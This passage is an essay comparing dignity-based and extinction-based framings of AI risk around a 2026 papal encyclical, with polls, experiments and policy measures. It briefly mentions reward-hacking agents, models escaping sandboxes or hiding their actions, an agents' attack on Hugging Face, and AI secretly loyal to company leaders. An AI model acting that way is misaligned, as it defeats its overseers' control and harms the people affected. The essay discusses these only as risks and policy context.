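"Disarmed" is the strongest of the three expressions. In his speech at the Vatican launch, *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) said he had chosen the word to attract attention and awaken consciences. He compared AI with nuclear energy and said it must be "freed from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". Disarming AI in this sense would probably slow its development, because companies and governments hurry largely for fear of one another. But if every country pooled its researchers in one laboratory that shared its results fairly and worked as fast as it could, nobody would be racing for dominance, and a safety researcher might still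 be just as worried about what the laboratory was building.

*Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, says that Leo's encyclical called for robust regulation of AI and a slowdown of the technology. This is accurate about regulation but too strong about a slowdown. Most readers would take it to mean that the Pope wants companies to delay building better models, and none of the three paragraphs goes that far.

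### How PauseAI used the encyclical

PauseAI responded the day after the Vatican released the encyclical with *Let's disarm AI, says Pope Leo*. The article quotes the sentence about slowing things down but leaves out the one about adopting AI. It also quotes Leo's alarm at the "remarkable pace" of development and his view that profit cannot justify sacrificing jobs, because the human person is "an end, not a means". PauseAI then adds its own demands, asking readers to sign a statement for a ban on superintelligence, write to their elected officials for a pause, and join a local group.

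PauseAI connects Leo's argument to its own through consent, though it does not claim that he supports a pause. Leo objects to a few people imposing their moral vision on everyone else, and PauseAI objects that companies are racing "without democratic consent". This agreement does not depend on any forecast about extinction. But PauseAI also tells its readers that Leo's choice of subject suggests he thinks AI is the most pressing issue of our time. It does not mention that he never discusses superintelligence, which might matter to someone about to sign a statement against it.

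### The September debate on a pause

By September 2026 some AI companies were themselves asking for a slowdown. ABC News names Anthropic among several that wanted to give safety measures time to catch up. According to National Catholic Register's *Can Pope Leo Help Stop the 'AI Arms Race'?*, Anthropic had called for a "global freeze" on AI advances, and OpenAI had called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading projects and reduce catastrophic risk. Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" by his opponents.

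*Experts* (Christian, 2026) reported that two Catholic specialists in AI thought the industry's calls were worth heeding. On 16 September Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, spoke about AI at a conference in the Italian Parliament, according to EWTN News' *Cardinal Parolin says nations should work together* (2026). The Catholic Herald's *Cardinal Parolin on AI* quotes him as saying that "the future of humanity" was at stake. The same day, America magazine published *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* (Wysocki, 2026), which claims that Leo had been talking about a pause long before the "recent pandemonium". That claim is fair if a pause means taking time before using AI, but harder to defend if it means what PauseAI wants.

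Leo could have clarified this on his flight from France on 28 September, when a reporter asked what the United States and China should do to keep their AI safe. He said he wanted political leaders, AI leaders and social organisations to "sit down and talk", but he named neither country and did not mention a pause. He was more critical of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI. The Tablet's *Aboard Papal Plane From France, Pope Leo XIV Speaks on AI* (2026) reports him saying that the head of the company claimed to have found a way to put guardrails into AI, but also wanted no limits or government regulation.

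Pope Leo also described the Vatican's commission on AI, which began as a way to coordinate the use of AI inside Vatican City, according to The Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026). Leo now hopes its work will help ensure that AI does not "destroy humanity or remove humanity from the conversation", a phrase that covers the fears of both the extinction framing and the dignity framing. He said he was "relatively optimistic" that people could prevent both outcomes.

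Matthew Sanders, whose company builds AI products for the Catholic Church, told Religion News Service that a pope who called for a halt would "basically just be wasting his time", because the AI race was geopolitical. The companies' own calls for a slowdown weaken this argument, since a pope would not be asking for something that every leading developer opposes. But Sanders is right that a halt would require more than the companies' agreement.

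### Six measures compared

On most concrete measures, people who argue from human dignity and people who argue from human extinction agree or could accept each other's demands. The table gives one or two representative positions for each.

| Measure | From dignity | From extinction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in training the most advanced models | Leo's encyclical wants governments able to slow AI, but requests no pause | PauseAI demands one | Partial agreement |
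| Independent tests before release | Leo's encyclical asks for rigorous evaluation and independent oversight | The 2023 letter proposing a six-month pause asked for audits by outside experts | Agreement |
| Treaty or other international agreement | Parolin wants international cooperation, The Catholic Herald reports; Benanti wants binding treaties | OpenAI wants an international organisation, National Catholic Register reports | Agreement on the principle |
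| Ban on autonomous weapons | The Holy See asks for one | The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter asked for one | Agreement, for different reasons |
| Labour protection | Leo's encyclical makes protecting jobs the general rule | PauseAI warns of job losses but asks for a pause | Mostly indifference |
| Shared control of data | Leo's encyclical opposes leaving data solely in private hands | *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends restricting access to dangerous systems | Conflict, if sharing extends to the models |

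The two sides agree on independent tests but disagree about what to test. For Leo, an inspector should check whether a program discriminates against the poor and whether anyone answers for its mistakes. A safety researcher would want the inspector to check whether the model can escape from a sandbox or hide what it is doing. One law could require both, and probably should. But a test just before release comes too late for some of the dangers that concern safety researchers, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, so they also need inspectors inside the company during training.

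A pause is harder to agree on, partly because people use the word for different things. The 2023 letter proposed a six-month pause. The October 2025 statement proposed a ban on superintelligence, with conditions for lifting it but no end date, and left companies free to improve ordinary tools. The kind of freeze the Register attributes to Anthropic would stop advances everywhere at once. Inspectors could check compliance better than with most software, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. But developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips, so a limit on computing power would have to fall every year to keep working.

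A long pause would delay some of the technologies that Leo praised in his launch speech as "capable of alleviating immense suffering". Patients would lose something, but hospitals could limit the loss by continuing to adopt existing AI while companies stopped training new models. A person could consistently want both a pause in training and faster adoption in medicine. That is almost the reverse of what paragraph 106 recommends, but it would still be compatible with a concern for dignity, provided the hospitals used AI well.

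The more serious difficulty is that if everyone stops training on the same day, the companies with the best models keep their lead, and the power that comes with it, for as long as the pause lasts. A safety researcher may welcome this, since inspectors can watch three companies more easily than three hundred. Leo, who complains of "new monopolies", would have reason to ask for something in return, such as public access to the frozen models or a share of the profits. Public access might satisfy him but alarm the safety researcher, because there is no way to recall a model once people have downloaded it.

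### Who decides what a moral AI values

The two framings conflict most sharply over alignment. In paragraph 107, Leo warns that AI systems will carry the moral outlook of whoever controls them as an "invisible infrastructure". He argues that making AI more moral does not solve the problem "if that morality is determined by a few".

Anthropic, for example, trains its model Claude partly on what it calls a constitution, a long document describing the values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic's staff wrote the document and can rewrite it. A woman who asks Claude whether to move her father into a care home will get an answer shaped by those values, and so will everyone else who asks. If a priest gave her the same advice, she would know his point of view and could ask someone else, but she may not notice what a chatbot treats as normal.

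Safety researchers can fairly reply that an uncontrollable system serves nobody's values. Even if an elected world assembly wrote a perfect constitution for AI, with every religion and every poor country fairly represented, it would have no effect if training then taught the system to chase a high score by any available means, as it taught OpenAI's agents. On this view, arguing about whose values to give an AI system is worthwhile only once people have learned how to give it any values reliably.

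Whoever learns to make AI obey reliably will gain a great deal of power. A company could use an AI that always obeys to dominate people, for example by spying on opponents, running a police force or writing every voter a personal letter, which it could not safely do with an AI that often disobeys. Technical success would therefore make Leo's problem worse unless someone had already settled who gives the orders. Companies would also have much less reason to share control once they had succeeded.

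Some people in the safety community accept this. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published an analysis of how a small group could use AI to seize power in a country. They fear, among other things, that a system could be secretly loyal to a company's leaders while looking perfectly aligned to everyone else. They recommend audits for hidden loyalties and published rules on how AI systems should behave, both of which fit paragraph 107 well.

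Companies could also ask more people which principles an AI should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a small model on the resulting principles. The model performed about as well as one trained on Anthropic's own principles and showed less social bias. This is encouraging, but 1,000 Americans are still few by Leo's standard, and Anthropic decided whether to run the experiment and what to do with the result.

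Leo also faces a difficulty, because he does not believe a majority can make something right. On the same trip to France, he spoke out about a new assisted dying law that an elected parliament had passed. If the whole world voted for a chatbot that helped people arrange assisted deaths, he would surely still object to it. So his complaint can't be only that too few people decide. It must also be that those few answer to nobody, and perhaps that they are mistaken about what people are for. The complaint about accountability can persuade people of any religion or none, but the complaint about what people are for depends on the Catholic account of human nature, which the rest of the world has not accepted.

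In practice the two demands are more compatible than the argument suggests. A government could fund research on controlling AI and also require companies to publish their models' intended values, let outsiders check for hidden values, and give the public a way to contest them. The demands conflict only if time is very short. Someone who expects superintelligence within two years might prefer a safe system with one company's values to waiting for a fair assembly. Leo would probably reply that people in a hurry have always argued this way, and that reply would often have been right in the past.

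### Anthropic's place at the launch

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped to present the encyclical, an awkward role given paragraph 107. Leo thanked him "in a special way" for coming and, in the name of the Church, accepted his invitation "to walk together, to listen and to speak". The Associated Press described the event as part of the Vatican's effort to engage Silicon Valley about AI's harms to people, and noted that popes do not usually launch their own encyclicals.

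The complaint in First Things about the Pope's embrace of AI companies has some merit. A photograph with Leo is worth more to Anthropic than a signature on the Rome Call, and it requires nothing of the company. Olah's presence could also suggest to an ordinary Catholic that the Church has examined Anthropic and judged it one of the good companies, which Leo never said.

The Vatican benefited as well. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) saw the encyclical as a sign that the Vatican was "aggressively positioning itself as a central moral authority" on technology, and having the people it criticises attend makes that role easier to establish. Olah included his own employer in his warning about commercial pressure and did not use the occasion to praise it. His presence did not put off campaigners who distrust the companies. In late October, Max Tegmark of the Future of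 Life Institute praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership" on AI, according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*.

On balance the invitation seems defensible, because Leo made no concessions in the text to get it. The real test will be whether he publicly points out when Anthropic's conduct does not match its promises, as he did with Nvidia in September.

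### Whose survival

A government that believes AI threatens survival may take measures it would not otherwise consider. Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998, describes how this can happen. A leader presents an issue as a threat to the existence of something people value and argues that it justifies exceptional measures. If the audience agrees, the issue is treated as an emergency instead of going through the debates and compromises of ordinary politics. The theory is about how people come to treat something as a threat, so it applies whether or not the threat is real.

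The policies a leader supports depend largely on what the leader says is in danger. Charles Camosy, a moral theologian at the Catholic University of America, told the National Catholic Register that "the survival of humanity" was at stake and that people should take powerful autonomous AI at least as seriously as nuclear weapons. If humanity is in danger, Americans and Chinese are on the same side and should slow down together. Trump also thinks AI is enormously powerful, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He often warns that America must stay ahead of China, and slowing down looks like surrender if the danger is to the nation.

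A warning about humanity's survival can easily turn into one about a nation's survival. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard. It explained that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and hinted that Germany was interested. The American government eventually responded by building the bomb. By July 1945 Szilard was collecting signatures against using it on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. If safety researchers convince a president that superintelligence could overpower the world, he may likewise decide that his country should get it first.

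Dignity is harder, though not impossible, to use in this way, because every person has it equally and a nation has none of its own. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a 2024 essay that a coalition of democracies should gain a lead in powerful AI so that authoritarian governments could not set the terms. Someone who cares about dignity could find that persuasive, since people in democracies are generally freer, and would then have a moral reason to race as well as a military one. The evangelicals who wrote to Trump also wanted America to win the AI race.

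Leo's own language is mixed. He borrowed the word "disarmed" from security policy, knowing that it was strong. But he followed it with "Disarming, however, is not enough. We must build," and told his listeners not to fear AI. Schneider, in *Pope Leo and the AI apocalypses*, reads the encyclical as an attempt to counter the secular apocalypses that have spread in the culture around AI. In September, Leo also asked for ordinary politics, with people from different sides meeting to talk. This makes him less likely to frighten a government into an AI race, but it may also make him less likely to get a treaty quickly, because governments rarely give up an advantage after an ordinary meeting.

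### Whether rivals can agree on dignity

Through much of 2026, the Holy See's diplomats addressed AI mostly in general terms. In June, one asked for a "rigorous assessment" of AI as a UN scientific panel prepared to present its work (Catholic Culture, *Vatican diplomat calls for ‘rigorous assessment’ of AI*). In July, another called for "robust governance" at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Catholic Culture, *Vatican diplomat calls for ‘robust governance’ of AI*). The Holy See proposed detailed treaty terms only for autonomous weapons.

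In September, Leo XIV (2026), in *Viaggio Apostolico in Francia*, explained the principle behind this work to diplomats at UNESCO, the UN cultural agency. He said that the future depends above all on respect for the dignity of every human being, and described the common good as the "social form" of that dignity. UNESCO was a good place to make the case because in 2021 all 193 of its member states, which then included China and Russia but not the United States, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI that has human dignity among its first values.

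Governments could vote for that recommendation without accepting any forecast about superintelligence, which is the main advantage of dignity language in diplomacy. An agreement based on extinction risk requires both sides to believe in the danger, and Trump calls it a hoax. But governments can all agree to protect dignity because each decides what that means at home. The same recommendation rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, yet China continues to surveil its citizens.

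Dignity can divide diplomats when they try to define it precisely. Will Jones, also of the Future of Life Institute, told the National Catholic Register that the Vatican had successfully fostered cooperation on nuclear proliferation and human cloning, but cloning is a weaker example than he suggests. In the early 2000s almost every government was willing to ban cloning to produce babies. The Holy See, the United States and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research, because they believed that it too violated human dignity. Other countries disagreed, the negotiations collapsed, and no treaty was ever adopted, even on the narrower ban. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against all cloning "incompatible with human dignity" by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. China voted against it.

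The survival framing has done more to help enemies agree than its critics allow. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other. Each side had a selfish reason to care whether the other complied, because the other's missiles could kill its people. A government has no comparable reason to care whether a rival government treats its own workers or patients with dignity. An American president might regret that a Chinese hospital lets a program deny patients treatment, but he would not give up anything important to prevent it.

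Rival states can share the language of dignity, but if they believe AI could cause human extinction, they also share an interest in preventing it. That interest probably matters more for a treaty on the most advanced AI. Appeals to dignity would help most with the parts of the treaty that don't affect anyone's survival, such as a fair share of the benefits for countries without a leading AI company. Those countries have votes at the UN, and they may not support a freeze that simply protects the lead of two powerful states.

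The Pope could also contribute as a mediator under either framing. Brian Green, a technology ethicist who has advised the Vatican, argued in the Register that no religion other than Catholicism is both large enough and centralised enough to lead the moral discussion on AI. The Holy See has no AI company to protect. It also has experience as a mediator. In 1978, Argentina and Chile were close to war over some islands, and John Paul II sent a cardinal who helped to stop them. They signed a treaty six years later. But both countries were largely Catholic and accepted his help. After Leo offered the Vatican for peace talks between Russia and Ukraine, he admitted that the Holy See lacked the political leverage to bring them together.

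China would be harder still. The Holy See recognises Taiwan and has no formal diplomatic relations with Beijing, and they have long disputed the appointment of bishops. Green thinks the United States is at least willing to listen to the Pope, but that China is "absolutely not willing". Paolo Carozza, an expert in international law at Notre Dame, called the prospects for meaningful agreements on AI "very poor". Victor Gaetan, who writes about Vatican diplomacy, saw no evidence that either power wanted to negotiate restraint, and doubted that anything short of a disaster would compel them to. That now looks a little too pessimistic, because Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September to explore a way of notifying each other about AI incidents that affect national security. They did so to protect their own countries, and didn't need to agree about human dignity.

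## Whether the two messages help or crowd out each other

Even where the two framings support the same policies, people on each side worry that the other side's message gets in the way of their own.

The more common complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in Nature that described warnings about existential risk as "fearmongering" and called for discussion of "actual risks" instead. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps, one of which is that extinction talk increases hype and investment in AI. It replies that ChatGPT is more likely to have caused both the investment and the worry. Even if extinction talk attracted money, companies would still have reason to care about present harms that damage their brands.

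Olle Häggström made the opposite complaint about Leo's encyclical, that talk of present harms makes the risk of extinction seem unserious. Someone who hears a long sermon about biased software and low pay may conclude that these are the worst harms AI can cause.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the first complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

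Study 1 had 3,000 American participants in February 2024. Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings, compared with the control group.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
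| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The last column shows the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

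The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. But in Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, as the critics predict. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3, so it may well have been chance.

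Hoes had no obvious wish to help the AI safety community. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* complains that she called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results. Any bias she had would therefore have worked against her own finding.

The experiments used only five headlines, which is very little compared with years of news. Participants could also rate every danger as highly worrying, whereas a foundation with one grant to award has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi have weakened the claim that individuals get distracted, but considers the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulators' attention still open.

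The experiments provide less evidence about Häggström's worry. One group read only about immediate harms, but the paper's main text does not report whether those headlines made people less afraid of extinction. The headlines were also about problems such as bias, and someone can read about a biased hiring program without learning anything about human dignity.

### Which messages people find persuasive

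Campaigners tested 18 messages on six themes against each other in an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and did badly in every age group, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

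This result counts against using the word "extinction" to start a mass movement. The paper's explanation is that people engage with dangers they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. But some message has to lose in a forced choice, so the result cannot show whether hearing about jobs makes people care less about extinction.

If that explanation is right, a real incident could change the result, and there is some evidence that one did. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In late July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August the script described the agents' attack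 on Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified and no longer saw talk of catastrophe as scaremongering.

Engagious also came closest to testing the two framings together. Its script began with present problems, including jobs, harm to children and privacy, before moving to the attack and future catastrophe. The first version included the argument that AI makes people dumber, which was poorly received because users did not think it was true of themselves. The second version replaced it with the argument that AI is "dehumanizing", which scored much better, slightly more so among liberals.

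These results suggest that a message close to dignity can prepare people for a warning about catastrophe, but they are far from proof. The report gives no scores, the researchers changed several things between the rounds, and no group heard the warning about catastrophe without first hearing about present harms. An experiment could test this by giving some people the dignity message, some the extinction message, and others both, in either order.

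The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports wording tests that included a value close to dignity. In August 2023, 36 people in groups of six discussed AI using several values, including that "all human beings in the world are entitled to the same rights". The institute's larger survey experiments, with 7,867 people, dealt with understanding AI and its biases, so they do not compare this value with a warning of catastrophe either.

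Longer arguments about extinction can greatly change people's estimates of the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. People who attend such an event are unusual, and a parish congregation might react quite differently.

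Describing a present harm as more urgent does not always make people more worried about it. In March 2024, Anil Menon and a colleague told some Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, and others that it would arrive in 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, those given the 2026 date were not significantly more alarmed. A bishop who preaches about unemployment may therefore find it as hard to change listeners' minds as a safety researcher does.

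### What polls show about believers and the encyclical

Surveys of religious people tend to ask how they use AI, and questions about extinction are hard to find. Christianity Daily's *Barna Survey Finds Nearly Half of Practicing Christians Trust AI* (2026) reports that 48% of practising Christians in a Barna Group survey trusted AI to help them grow spiritually. Christians and pastors were also deeply concerned about its effect on faith and spiritual authority. A later Christianity Daily article, *44% of Practicing Christians Use AI* (2026), adds that practising Christians use AI more often than most Americans do. They want guidance from their pastors, who would have to convey either message to them, but only about 12% of pastors feel equipped to give it.

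The closest evidence on regulation concerns an unusual case, AI that could have experiences of its own. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed the public about such systems and found that more religious people were more likely to support regulating them now, and banning them. This fits the Catholic insistence that machines must not take the place of humans, but people could support such a ban without fearing extinction.

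There is little sign that Leo XIV's encyclical quickly changed how Americans in general feel about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in late June 2026, a month after the Vatican released the encyclical, compared with 50% a year earlier. That difference is about the size of the margin of error. Even a larger rise would have been hard to attribute to the encyclical, because so much else happened in AI that year.

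In an Economist/YouGov poll that began four days after the encyclical's release, 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and Leo had the best net rating of the public figures in the poll, according to OSV News' *Pope has high favorability rating after AI encyclical*. Catholic Review adds that 61% agreed with him on a point about AI. These results show that he was saying something popular, but they cannot show that he persuaded anyone, because a poll taken afterward does not measure what the same people thought before.

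Voters can agree with a message about AI without treating AI as a priority. They were worried about AI in September 2026, but Scanlon (2026) reports in *Washington Letter* that they still put economic issues first. That may favour the message about jobs, which are already an economic issue.

### The precedent of *Laudato Si'*

Researchers studied Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment much more thoroughly. *The Francis Effect* (George Mason University, 2015) reports surveys of the same Americans in spring, before the encyclical came out, and in October, after Francis had visited the United States. The sample had 905 people, 222 of them Catholics, according to Commonweal.

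Religion News Service's *Pope moves needle on global warming a little* (2015) reports that the share of Catholics certain that global warming was happening rose from 31% to 44%. Asked directly about Francis, 6% of Catholics said he had influenced their views a lot, 6% some and 23% a little, while half said not at all. Francis may not have caused all of the rise, because the researchers had no comparison group that had never heard of the encyclical, and governments were preparing for the Paris climate conference that autumn.

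In the summer of 2015, fewer than one in three Americans, and only 40% of Catholics, knew that Pope Francis was trying to make global warming a priority for the Church, according to NORC's *New Survey On Americans’ Views On Papal Encyclical On Climate Change* (2015).

The encyclical may have widened the political divide over climate change among people who knew about it. *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* compared them with people who did not. Liberals who knew about the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than other liberals, while conservatives who knew about it were less concerned than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics, whose politics conflicted with the Pope's message, tended to resolve the conflict by treating him as less credible. People who follow the news closely often hold stronger partisan views anyway, so this comparison alone cannot prove that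 the encyclical widened the divide.

An experiment with 1,212 American adults avoided that problem through random assignment, and its result was more hopeful. Briefly reminding some of them of Pope Francis before asking about climate change made them more likely to see it as a moral issue, and the effect was especially clear among Republicans. The two findings are compatible, since a short reminder of a popular Pope in a survey may work well on Republicans who have not yet heard a commentator argue against him.

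*Processing the papal encyclical through perceptual filters* describes a mechanism that would explain this. People judge a message partly by its accuracy and partly by whether it, and the person delivering it, suit their own group's values. Once a pope becomes identified with one party, the other party's supporters have a reason to discount whatever he says.

### How far the climate results apply to AI

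Americans were divided by party over climate change long before 2015, but they are less divided over AI. The conservatives in the Engagious groups disliked "more regulation" in general but accepted specific rules, and most of the men who worried that China would not restrain itself supported a binding international agreement. Leo therefore has a better chance than Francis had of persuading people on both sides, but he also has more agreement to lose if his involvement makes AI a partisan issue.

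Donald Trump calls fears about AI a hoax, and he and Pope Leo had already quarrelled in public over the war in Iran. PRRI's *2026 American Identity Presentation Slides* (2026), from a survey taken just before the encyclical, show that 73% of Democrats viewed Leo favourably, compared with 47% of Republicans. So did 75% of white Catholics, but only 41% of white evangelicals. *Pope Leo is very popular, though partisan polarization is growing, survey finds* (Hertzler-McCain, 2026) puts his favourable rating among all US Catholics at 78%. An evangelical pastor may be a better messenger for white evangelicals, with either framing.

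In *Laudato Si'*, Francis repeated climate scientists' main warning, so anyone he persuaded moved closer to their position. Leo's encyclical leaves out extinction, the danger AI safety researchers fear most. A reader it persuades to care about exploited workers may become more open to a warning about extinction, less open, or neither. The studies of *Laudato Si'* do not help decide which, because nobody in them was comparing two dangers.

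Myrick and Comfort, in *The Pope, Politics, and Climate Change*, gave 415 people a news story about either climate change or poverty, and only some versions included the Pope. Researchers could adapt this design to AI by varying both the messenger (a pope or a scientist) and the message (dignity or extinction). They could then tell whether people were responding to the argument or to the person making it.

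### Newspapers and lawmakers

Effects on opinion are the easiest to measure, and researchers have measured them best. The evidence on attention is only rough. Trippenbach and colleagues found that very few people searched the internet for "AI extinction", even after the famous 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after confiding in chatbots. This suggests that a present harm can create interest in regulation where a warning about extinction did not. But searches measure readers' interest rather than news coverage, so researchers would have to count both extinction stories and other AI stories over time to find out whether one pushes the other out of the news.

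Government actions offer some evidence for both views. In October 2023 more than 100 organisations and individuals, including unions and charities, complained that Britain's AI Safety Summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI by focusing on the most advanced systems, which looks like crowding out. But the same week President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests and also told agencies to address discrimination and protect workers. The European Union's AI Act similarly bans social scoring and regulates models that pose systemic risks. These examples don't show what governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

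The evidence on the encyclical's influence in Washington is testimony from people who hope it is influential. *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* (Flores, 2026) reports that Catholic policy experts saw the encyclical shaping conversations about AI and thought it could help lead to rules on children's online safety and worker protections. By August, Bill Gates and a congressman from Silicon Valley had endorsed it, according to *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* (McLellan, 2026). But a politician risks very little by endorsing it, and some of the work on these rules would have happened anyway, since the Senate Judiciary Committee approved its bill on AI companions for minors almost a month before the Vatican released the encyclical.

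Lawmakers may not need to choose between the messages to win support for a law. In the first round of focus groups, Engagious found that people backed all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The final script's policies included government tests of AI systems, compulsory reports of dangerous incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, and a mother thinking only of her son's chatbot might support all three.
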